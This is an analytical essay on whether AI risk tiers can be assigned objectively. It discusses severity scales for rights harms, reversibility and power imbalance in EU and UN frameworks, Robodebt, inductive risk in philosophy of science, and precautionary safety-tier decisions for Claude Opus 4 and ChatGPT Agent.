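One objection specific to numerical scales is that they suggest rights can be partly given up. Orwat and colleagues argue that accepting a violation of rights for a certain percentage of people means denying those people equal moral worth. Malgieri and Santos (2025) respond to this objection in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*. They agree that a violation either happens or doesn't, but say that interference with a right comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there interferes more, filming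 them in their living room more still, and filming them on the toilet about as much as possible. The EU's Court of Justice also reasons this way. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 surveillance case, it referred to "measuring the seriousness" of an interference.

This answer seems to work well for privacy, which governments can legally limit for strong enough reasons. It works less well for dignity, which European law treats as inviolable, so a low score can't make a practice acceptable if it violates someone's dignity.

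### Money, rankings and court rulings

An assessor needs a common measure to compare harms to different rights. Money is the most obvious one, but the European Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it couldn't put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights.

Courts put prices on some harms when they award damages. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Bindl*, a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. An assessor could use such awards to compare a data leak with damage to property. At €400 each, a million unlawful transfers would be as bad as a fire that destroyed €400 million of buildings.

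Few people would accept without argument that damages measure how severe a harm is. A court awards damages to compensate a particular claimant, and the sum needn't reflect how bad it would be for a company to do the same thing to a million people. Damages also leave out harms for which nobody sues. Malgieri and Santos warn that assessors who look only for measurable losses will mostly find economic and medical ones, and will give little weight to other violations of rights. The Court of Justice has tried to avoid this in data protection law by ruling that non-material damage needn't reach a minimum level of seriousness, and that fear of misuse of one's data can count as such damage.

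Ordinal scales avoid prices by ranking harms without measuring how far apart they are. They work well within a single right, as the example of staring and filming shows. But an assessor can't use a ranking alone to decide whether filming 10,000 people in a crowd is worse than filming one person at home, because that depends on how much worse it is to film someone at home. Somebody has to choose the size of that gap, as they do when they turn "low", "medium" and "high" into numbers.

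A ranking within each right also doesn't show how to compare one right with another. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* applies a method called FRIAct to a practical case. FRIAct avoids comparing rights by giving a system a separate score for each right in the EU's Charter, which keeps useful information that a total would lose. But a regulator who wants to assign one tier still needs a rule for a system that does badly on privacy and well on everything else.

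Malgieri and Santos propose rating an interference as low, medium or high on several parameters, including how long it lasts, how many people it involves and how serious the people affected think it is. They acknowledge that each parameter has weaknesses. For example, counting the legal rules a company has broken can mislead. A company that doesn't tell people they can withdraw their consent breaks at least four provisions of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, but all four serve the same purpose.

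People's own views of a harm complicate both sides of the debate. The European Court of Human Rights considers the applicant's perception as well as what is objectively at stake. How upset people are is a fact that a survey can estimate. But someone who has faced discrimination all their life may barely react to one more instance, and deciding whether that makes the harm any smaller requires a value judgement.

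Gasiola and colleagues suggest that past court rulings can help to compare different rights. In *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice held that a search engine's economic interest alone couldn't justify a potentially serious interference with someone's privacy. *Tele2 Sverige* concerned laws that made companies keep traffic and location data to help fight crime. The Court held that only the fight against serious crime could justify such laws.

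However, these rulings compare particular interferences with particular benefits and don't rank whole rights. If one court puts privacy before profit and another puts public safety before privacy, it doesn't follow that even a tiny gain in safety justifies closing a profitable business. Orwat and colleagues add that courts rule only when somebody sues, so relying on them could take years and leave many gaps. They would rather have democratic bodies make these choices.

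### What people and laws already agree on

The objectivist's best reply is that critics give too much weight to the hard cases. Hardly anybody would rank the four examples of staring and filming differently. Few people would say that a badly targeted advertisement is worse than a wrongful imprisonment, whatever their theory of privacy or justice. An assessor can use such comparisons without first settling what dignity means, much as a doctor can tell a broken leg from a bruise without a theory of health.

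Law has also settled many priorities that people might otherwise dispute. The European Court of Human Rights calls the right to life and the prohibition of torture the "most fundamental provisions" of the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments may suspend some rights in a national emergency, but never the bans on torture and slavery. Under the GDPR, a company that neglects duties such as keeping records can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for breaking the law's basic principles or infringing people's rights over their data. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act's list of high-risk uses as another such ranking.

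An assessor who follows these priorities doesn't have to consult their own values, and a second assessor can check the result. Some of the current disagreement may also come from ignorance. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many organisations in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically (FRA, 2025). Two firms that rate the same harm differently may just need better guidance.

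This reply refutes the claim that all severity ratings are arbitrary. But legal priorities are still value judgements, which people can contest even after a legislature has voted. The priorities are also less complete than they look. Malgieri and Santos note that the European Convention does not explicitly rank rights, and that the late position of its ban on discrimination should not be taken to mean that discrimination matters least. Fines are also an imperfect guide to severity, because legislators may set them high to deter companies and not only because the offence is grave.

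People also agree most about harms that differ greatly in severity, such as an irritating advertisement and a wrongful imprisonment, but a regulator drawing a cut-off often has to compare harms of similar severity. New technology can also call into question a priority that seemed settled. For example, a city may have decided years ago that the safety benefits of street cameras outweighed the loss of privacy. Orwat and colleagues point out that cameras with facial recognition can intrude far more than older ones, so the city would have to weigh safety against privacy again.

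## Whether reversibility and power belong to the technology or to society

The severity of a harm can depend on what happens after it. A wrongly rejected claim for sick pay is a nuisance if an official corrects it within a week, but the claimant can lose their home if nobody does. Critics of objective tiers use cases like this to argue that severity comes from society, not the technology. They mostly have two properties in mind, reversibility and power imbalance. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo a harm. Power imbalance means that affected people cannot refuse, contest or escape what the operator of a system does to them.

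### Reversibility and power in the AI Act

The AI Act's *Article 7* contains eleven criteria that the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk list or removes one. Companies don't apply them to their own products. Four of the criteria concern reversibility and power:

- how far people depend on the outcome, particularly if it is "not reasonably possible to opt-out";
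- how far there is an "imbalance of power" between the deployer and the people affected, or how vulnerable those people are because of their status, knowledge, economic circumstances, age or similar factors;
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical solutions available;
- how far existing EU law offers effective redress, not counting claims for damages.

Under the reversibility criterion, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or ...". But the Commission can add a use to the list only if it poses a risk of these harms, so it can never leave a use off because the harms are easy to undo. It can still treat some harms as harder to reverse than others, and it can take a good appeal system into account as redress.

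Legislators can't have based this rule on measurements, because people do reverse some of these harms quickly. Suppose face-matching gates at an airport reject dark-skinned travellers more often than others, and a border guard lets each of them through five minutes later. The delay is short, but the rule still treats the outcome as not easily reversible. One defence is that letting the travellers through doesn't undo the discrimination. Legislators may also have wanted to stop providers from arguing that a complaints line makes any harm trivial. Either way, they decided in advance how to treat the facts about reversal.

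### Scale, scope and remedy

Human rights policy used similar criteria before there were AI laws. In 2011 the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed a non-binding set of Guiding Principles for businesses. Under these principles, companies judge a harm's severity by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character".

The United Nations' guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines irremediability as any limits on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money matters only to the extent that it can restore them. For example, €5,000 might fully restore someone whose car a company wrecked, but no amount could do so for someone whose child has died.

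The guide calls severity the "predominant factor" in human rights risk, though probability sometimes helps decide which problem to address first. A company that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed. If a factory poisons a village's well, for example, clean water delivered that week may prevent any lasting illness, but a year later it may be too late. An assessor therefore needs to know whether help will come and how soon.

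The United Nations also treats severity as relative to the other harms a company has identified, so the same harm could be at the top of one company's list and halfway down another's. This works for deciding what a company should do first, but not for a tier that is supposed to mean the same thing for every company.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adapted these ideas to AI in its *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The methodology, known as HUDERIA, is voluntary guidance for governments and companies. Assessors rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and the first three together make up severity. Scope includes how long the effects last and what share of a group they reach. For example, poor people may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits.

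In HUDERIA, reversibility also depends on who suffers the harm. The effort needed to recover may vary with a person's age and position in society, so a decision that one person can correct with a phone call might ruin another. The AI Act's reversibility criterion mentions only technical solutions, although its criterion on power and vulnerability covers some of these differences between people.

Under HUDERIA, assessors should investigate these differences. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) adds resources for collecting information about a system's design and setting. But the Council leaves each authority or project team to decide how to combine scale, scope, reversibility and probability.

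### The argument from social choice

The critics' argument has six steps:

1. The severity of a harm depends partly on whether people can reverse it, and on whether the people affected can refuse, contest or escape it.
2. Both of these depend on institutions, such as courts, appeal bodies, legal aid and competing suppliers.
3. Societies choose their institutions and could have chosen others.
4. Severity is therefore partly a product of social choices and not a property of the technology.
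5. Nobody can objectively assess something that is a product of social choices.
6. Nobody can therefore assign risk tiers objectively.

The United Nations and the Council of Europe both accept the opening claim about reversibility, since they define severity to include it. An objectivist could define severity more narrowly, as the damage when it happens, and record reversibility separately. This wouldn't change much, because a regulator would still need to know about reversibility to choose a sensible tier.

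### One error rate, two appeal systems

An invented case shows how much institutions can matter. Two countries use identical software to check claims for a benefit of €900 a month. In each, the software checks 100,000 claims a year and wrongly stops 1% of them. Everyone affected appeals and wins, but an appeal takes ten days in one country and three years in the other.

| | Ten-day appeals | Three-year appeals |
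| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims wrongly stopped each year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Money withheld from each claimant | About €296 | €32,400 |
| Total days without benefit from one year's errors | 10,000 | 1,095,000 |
| People waiting at any one time, once appeals have built up | About 27 | 3,000 |

No test of the software would reveal the difference between these countries, because the code and the error rate are the same. If severity is the number of days people go without their benefit, the harm is about 110 times as great in the second country.

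The table probably understates the difference. Both countries eventually repay every euro, but a claimant who waits ten days might borrow from a sister, while one who waits three years might lose their home. Repayment doesn't get the home back, so the harm isn't fully reversed by the United Nations' definition, even though the country has reversed the decision. Even ten days may be too long for someone with no savings whose rent is due tomorrow.

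The critics are right that reversibility isn't a property of the software alone. It depends on both the software and the institutions that use it. If the software stores the data and the rule behind each decision, an official can find a mistake in minutes. If it overwrites that information, even an excellent appeal body may be unable to work out what went wrong.

Reversibility can be a matter of fact even when it depends on choices society has made. An auditor could get every figure in the table from the benefit agencies' records. Parliaments chose the appeal systems, and voters who disagree about whether they chose well can still agree that an appeal takes three years.

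### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple automated arithmetic instead of a trained AI model, but it shows that errors a computer produces in bulk can last for years.

Australia calculated people's benefits fortnight by fortnight. Under Robodebt, the government often took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's yearly income was A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The calculation showed A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits, when the student had earned nothing, and the student got a demand for money they didn't owe. The student then had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years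 before.

From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal overturned some of these debts because an average didn't prove that anyone had been overpaid. The government didn't challenge those rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so officials kept using the same method against everyone else. People with the same false debt could fare very differently depending on whether they appealed. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid, and in 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million.

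Refunds restored the money but not everything people had lost. A Royal Commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Robodebt is a less clear-cut case than the invented one because its calculation was faulty, and a better one would have prevented most of the harm under any appeal system. But it supports the claim that institutions affect how long an error lasts. It also shows that investigators can establish this from tribunal rulings, payment records and testimony, even if Australians disagree about how generous welfare should be.

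### Who can refuse, appeal or leave

Power also depends on where people use the software. Suppose a benefits office and an online shop check identities with the same program, and it wrongly rejects 2% of people at both.

| | Benefits office | Online shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing the check | The claimant gets no benefit | The customer can't buy from this shop |
| Contesting a rejection | The claimant can appeal to a tribunal | The customer can complain, but the shop need not sell |
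| Leaving | No other office pays the benefit | Other shops sell the same goods |

An inspector could check every entry in this table. Most people would say the claimant has less power, because losing an income matters more than having to shop elsewhere, but the claimant also has a stronger right to contest a rejection. An assessor who wants a single rating for the "imbalance of power" has to decide whether that right makes up for having nowhere else to go.

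Formal rights are also a poor guide to how much power people have, but measurement can help. Suppose the benefits office wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 30% of them appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The office might advertise its 80% success rate, but only 240 people get their money (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.8) and the other 760 don't. If free legal advice doubled the share who appeal and the success rate stayed the same, 480 people would get their money. A regulator should therefore ask how many wrongly rejected people get a correction, as well as how many appeals succeed.

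The United Nations notes that people with claims against businesses often have less money, information and expertise than the other side, and that this can keep them from getting a remedy. Power imbalance can therefore make harms harder to reverse, so an assessor who scores the two separately may count one fact twice. If claimants can't afford a lawyer, for example, the assessor might add points for the imbalance and more points for the poor chance of reversal. This isn't always a mistake, because someone may think that being at another's mercy is bad in itself, even if nothing goes wrong, but the assessor should do it deliberately.

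Some questions about power remain open even when the facts are clear. A judge has enormous power over a defendant, who can't leave the courtroom, yet few people think this alone makes courts unjust. That power is much easier to justify if the judge has to follow the law and give reasons. People also disagree about consent. If an employee lets software monitor them because they are afraid of losing their job, one person may say the employee had a choice and another may say they didn't, even if both agree about the contract, the local job market and the employee's fears.

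### Whose interests the categories reflect

Some critics focus more on the people who write the categories than on courts and appeals. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that risk categories reflect and reproduce existing power structures. Fry draws on Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, who points out that some harms have no common measure. Regulators may still have to rank them, for instance by comparing the loss of species with an increase in poverty. Fry argues that regulators then rely on their own perceptions, which depend on their background and experience.

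The paper's best example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. Fry considers this a serious harm that may affect people's careers, and objects that the AI Act's categories omit it. Legislators who have never had an employer object to their hair might easily miss this harm.

That is a good reason to consult more people before writing a list, but it doesn't show that the resulting list is wrong. Wealthy legislators could correctly conclude that wrongly stopping someone's benefits is a serious harm. The EU's high-risk list covers decisions about public benefits and asylum, which mostly affect people with little power, and the Commission must consider power imbalances when it extends the list. To show that the list favours the powerful overall, Fry would need to compare the harms it leaves out with those it includes. Researchers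 could do part of this by asking affected groups which harms they have experienced and checking how many are on the list.

Fry also cites research on food inspections in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Inspectors worked under the same EU rules but used very different scoring methods and reached different results. Fry reports that scientists have no agreed method for assessing risk in the food industry, which has little to do with power and is a simpler explanation than the other possibility, that each country's officials favoured different interests.

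The word "irreversible" can be misleading in a legal category. According to Fry, the Australian government proposed in 2024 to call AI high-risk if its outcomes were "systemic, irreversible and perpetual", and its examples included systems that decide who gets a job. Applicants rejected by such a system can often find another job, so the government was either using "irreversible" loosely or had other reasons for including hiring.

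### An engineering version of the argument

The engineers Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) make a more moderate case in *Beyond the Triplet*, a paper for a conference on safety assessment. They argue that risk analysis is a political practice. The "triplet" is the three questions that engineers traditionally ask about a system: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

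Troxell and colleagues accept that hazards are real. A corrosive chemical can eat through a pipe whether or not anyone has noticed. But an assessor still has to decide how to describe the hazard. A chemical store might explode, leak into the groundwater, slowly poison its workers or set off failures at nearby plants, and each description draws attention to different victims. The assessor can't tell from probabilities alone which of these harms should count most. Troxell and colleagues conclude that people construct risk by making such judgements, but that this doesn't make it "arbitrary or purely subjective", because hazards, evidence and sound reasoning about probability still constrain the result.

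The paper recommends that assessors consider four further matters:

- who bears the harm and who gets the benefit;
- how the harm is spread over time, including damage that builds up slowly;
- whether people agreed to the risk, can control it and have a say in decisions about it;
- whether assessors can even list the kinds of harm that might occur.

The third of these is close to power imbalance. By including it, Troxell and colleagues treat power as something engineers should investigate, which an objectivist could welcome. An engineer assessing the identity checker could report that claimants have no alternative and that 76% of wrong rejections go uncorrected. The paper doesn't require the engineer to turn these findings into a number for the total risk, and it warns against ignoring what is hard to measure.

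Calling all this "political" may make it sound more contested than it is. Troxell and colleagues use the word for anything to do with how people organise their life together, and say that any field in which humans have a deciding role is political to some degree. On that definition, even the undisputed judgement that a bridge shouldn't collapse is political. Their argument shows that risk assessment always involves value judgements, but not that reasonable people disagree about all of them.

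### Death and published model weights

Some harms are irreversible whatever a society chooses. Death is the clearest example, because no court or compensation scheme can undo it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) rates harms as imperceptible, endurable or crushing. The worst category covers death and permanent, drastic reductions in quality of life, so irreversibility is part of its definition.

Institutions can change the probability that someone dies, but not whether the death is reversible. If hospital software fails to flag a patient's internal bleeding, the patient may survive in a ward where nurses check everyone each hour and die in one where they don't. Medicine has changed which cases are reversible, since doctors can now restart some hearts whose stopping would once have been final. But once doctors can no longer revive someone, death is equally irreversible under every legal system.

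Publicly releasing a model's weights is a more complicated case. Anyone with the weights (the model's parameters) and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. If it publishes them and thousands of people download copies, it can't get them back. A government could ban possession and search people's computers, but it could never be sure of finding every copy. This difficulty comes mainly from the technology rather than from any political decision, because digital files are easy to copy and hide.

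The critic can fairly answer that the company chose to publish the weights. The model is the same whether or not they are published, so only the company's decision makes the difference. But once the weights are public, society has to deal with the consequences of a release that no political decision can reverse.

An irreversible release of an AI model doesn't make every resulting harm irreversible. If criminals use the model to find a flaw in a popular program, engineers can fix the flaw, although they can't retrieve whatever the criminals have already stolen. If the model helps someone spread a deadly virus, nobody can undo the deaths. An assessor who records only that the release is "irreversible" misses this difference.

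Irreversibility matters because it removes the chance to correct a mistake, so it should count for more when people are unsure whether they are making one. A scientist who publishes the recipe for a cheap vaccine can't take it back, but hardly anyone would want them to, so irreversibility isn't bad in itself.

### How much reversibility and power should count

Once an assessor has measured reversibility and power, someone still has to decide how much weight to give them. Suppose one benefits system wrongly leaves 10,000 people without money for a day each, and another leaves ten people without money for 1,000 days each. Someone who cares only about the total will rate them equally, since both cause 10,000 days without money, while someone who thinks long harms are worse, because they wreck lives that a single missed day wouldn't, will put the second system in a higher tier. Evidence about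 evictions and illness could persuade the first person that the total is a poor measure of the damage. Even if they agreed about all the damage, they could still disagree about whether ruining a few lives is worse than inconveniencing thousands of people.

A regulator must also decide which institutions to assume. The EU assigns one tier to a use that may occur in 27 countries with different courts and waiting times. It could base the tier on the typical country, on the slowest, or on the remedies that the law promises everywhere. If appeals take ten days in 26 countries and three years in one, a tier based on the typical country would probably be lower than one based on the slowest. The choice depends on how far the regulator should burden providers everywhere to protect people in one country, which the waiting times don't show. Regulators could avoid part of the problem by giving extra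 duties only to deployers in places with slow appeals. But they would then need local information that they may not have when a product first goes on sale.

Taking institutions into account also raises a question of fairness. If a government cuts its tribunals' budget and appeals slow down, software that hasn't changed could move into a higher tier. The provider might reasonably complain that it is being held responsible for the government's neglect. Claimants could reply that they go without money during the delay, and that a provider who knows how slow the tribunals are should make fewer mistakes. Both sides could agree on the waiting times and the error rate and still disagree about who should bear the burden of slow appeals.

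## How much evidence is enough to assign a tier

People may agree about how bad a harm is but not know whether a particular system can cause it. An assessor who waits for certainty will never assign a tier, because another test could always reveal something new. Somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether that decision requires a value judgement.

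### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that deciding how much evidence is enough requires a value judgement. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence completely verifies one, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a factory inspector should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

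Rudner's argument applies even to a perfectly unbiased scientist, who still has to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Other philosophers had pointed out that scientists choose their topics and have personal biases. Critics could reply to them, but not to Rudner, that scientists choose topics before the science starts and that good scientists keep their feelings out of the laboratory.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. An assessor choosing between two tiers can wrongly put a harmless system in the higher tier (a false alarm) or a dangerous one in the lower tier (a miss).

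In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let the doctor and the vet weigh the consequences for their own patients.

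Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept that hypothesis either. Similarly, a bookmaker can offer odds of 4 to 1 without first deciding that those are the true odds. But Jeffrey admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that there might not be one.

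### The costs of a false alarm and a miss

Jeffrey assumed that a rational person chooses the action with the best expected outcome. Applied to two tiers, this gives a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The lower tier has an expected cost of p × M, and the higher tier has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The higher tier is therefore the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

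p > F / (F + M)

Suppose testers put the probability of danger at 0.05. A regulator who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm has a cut-off of 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01, and so chooses the higher tier. Another regulator, who agrees about every test result but thinks a miss is only four times as bad, has a cut-off of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and so chooses the lower tier. At a probability of 0.05, anyone who thinks a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm should choose the higher tier.

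Evidence can help estimate the harm from each kind of error. The harm from a miss (M), for example, depends on how much harm the higher tier's safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent only half of it, the other half happens in either tier, so M is half as large and the second regulator's cut-off rises from 0.2 to about 0.33. But no measurement can show how many blocked questions from honest biologists are as bad as one death.

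People sometimes agree on this value judgement. If engineers suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, almost everyone would want to delay the flight. Hansson uses this example to explain why science and policy need different standards of proof. Scientists generally try harder to avoid false alarms than misses when they decide what belongs in a textbook. Inconclusive signs that a chemical is toxic don't meet that standard, but they may still be a good reason to protect people from it.

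### Judgements made during the research

Jeffrey's division of labour works best if the probability is free of value judgements. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that it often isn't, because researchers face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion.

Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They fed rats dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote.

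A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers than one who treats them all as cancer. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce bias in these choices, but the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognise slides from those rats. The choices affected policy, since Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 evaluation.

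Researchers must also decide how large a difference between the dosed and undosed rats counts as a real effect. A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, a small effect is easy to miss. If a dose gives cancer to one extra rat in every 100, there is about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that a group of 50 will have no extra cancers.

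Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject Douglas's conclusion. They say scientists can make mistakes whatever standard of evidence they use, but this alone doesn't show that they need social values to set the standard. They also point out that scientists almost never accept a theory because of one statistical test, and they expect that bringing in social values would make scientific disagreements harder to resolve. This is persuasive for theories that scientists can check in many ways over many years, but less so when a developer has only a few tests and a launch date to meet.

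A tester who uses the usual 5% significance level may not make any personal value judgement. But Magnus (2022) argues in *The scope of inductive risk* that the values in such cases may belong to an institution or to people in the past.

### Reporting the uncertainty instead

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that researchers can avoid these value judgements by saying exactly how uncertain they are. They can report a range for the number of tumours instead of choosing one count. They can also repeat the analysis at several significance levels and show how the result changes. If they can't give a probability, they can simply say that an outcome is possible.

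His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its report authors. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, so someone still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that researchers can keep weakening the statement until it is as secure as "coal burns", which anyone can accept without making a value judgement. He argues this because he wants legitimate democratic institutions, not a handful of experts, to choose society's goals.

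Betz's strategy of making weaker but more certain statements seems to work for a scientific report, but such statements are less useful for choosing a tier. "This model could possibly help someone make a weapon" is about as certain as "coal burns", but it gives little reason to put the model in a high tier, because the same is true of a university library.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined that the model needed this tier but "could not rule out" that it did. The relevant threshold was an earlier version of Anthropic's lower weapons threshold that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

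One of the tests was a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Each group had eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

The online primer *Claude 4* gives average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group using Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The second score was 2.53 times the first. This was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the higher tier. If the margins show the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12), so the caution was reasonable.

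A good written plan is also far from a working weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which an earlier version of Claude gave no detectable help with basic biology tasks. But the trial had only eight participants, and even those without Claude did surprisingly well. Anthropic took their success as a hint that a lack of hands-on skill might stop fewer novices than many experts had assumed. The trial is weak evidence either way, and Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger one.

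Anthropic's policy already covered this uncertainty. When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that a model had to have the higher protections unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The company expected the protections to block some legitimate questions and use more computing power, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

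The phrase "could not rule out" depends on an unstated probability cut-off. Under the error-cost rule, if Anthropic rules out a danger only when its probability is below 1%, it is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with only four times as bad if the cut-off is 20%. The cut-off must be above zero, because Anthropic didn't apply ASL-3 to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 despite some evidence of danger. In the same trial, people using Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the internet group, but Anthropic judged that the model was not close to the threshold.

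### ChatGPT Agent and later models

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it would treat the system as "High" for biological and chemical weapons, although it had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed:

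| Test | Result for ChatGPT Agent |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert score of 42% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | Above 63%, the 80th-percentile score for PhD experts, but not above the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | Above the average human score of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
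| Ten very hard biology questions that need a literature search | Four correct, against an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3 |

The choice of comparison makes a large difference. On the test of unwritten knowledge, ChatGPT Agent did better than most individual experts but no better than their consensus. The last test may also overstate the improvement, because the testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

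OpenAI also invited seven experts to try dangerous tasks with a version without safeguards. The experts thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. They also found errors that could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI argued mainly that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the High threshold. Each improvement since then looked minor, but several together could take a model over the threshold. It also noted that its tests gave only a lower bound on the model's abilities. These are good reasons to think the probability of danger wasn't negligible, but they don't show how high it had to be before OpenAI acted. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) was more open about the value judgement, saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to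 release the model without such safeguards.

OpenAI gave the same explanation when it put a later model, gpt-5-thinking, in the High tier for biology and chemistry. By March 2026 it was also using safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. GPT-5.4 Thinking was its first general-purpose model to have them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

A tier can therefore reflect either a finding or a precaution. OpenAI put Astra at its Critical threshold for cyberattacks in September 2026 citing something the model could do, but put ChatGPT Agent at High citing something it might be able to do. Someone who sees only the labels can't tell the difference, and might wrongly conclude that OpenAI proved ChatGPT Agent could help a novice make a weapon.

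### What an absence of harm shows

As in the earlier example of 300 tests, a record without harm supports an upper bound on the probability of harm, not a probability of zero. The same limit applies when developers argue that a system belongs in a lower tier because it has never hurt anyone. For 3,000 independent trials without harm, the 95% bound is the probability of harm per trial, r, that would give such a record only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − r)^3,000 = 0.05 gives r as about one in 1,000. The developer would need about three million harmless trials to bring the bound down to one in a million.

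Choosing 95% confidence is also a judgement about how much certainty is enough. At 99%, the same 3,000 trials give an upper bound of about one in 650. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook as saying that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels and that they had become established without rigorous justification.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the developer had run 30 prompts 100 times each, and the model nearly always responded to a prompt in the same way, the 3,000 trials would provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The upper bound would then be close to 10%. An absence of harm among ordinary customers also provides very little evidence about what would happen if terrorists used the model. If nobody has tried to make a weapon with a model, the fact that nobody has succeeded is no evidence that the model is safe.

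### Whether Jeffrey's reply works for tiers

A tester can report a probability of 0.05, but a regulator has to decide whether or not to put the system in the higher tier. Jeffrey wanted the doctor or the vet to make this kind of choice instead of the scientist. His reply supports a division of labour in which testers estimate the probability and a regulator decides how bad each error would be, but the tier still depends on the regulator's value judgement.

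Philosophers still disagree about how far scientists can avoid the second task. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* defends Jeffrey's reply, while Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements in practice. This dispute matters less for tiers than for science in general, because assigning a tier is a practical decision. Even Uygun Tunç and Tunç, who want to keep social values out of scientific inference, treat the evidence needed for a practical decision as a separate question.

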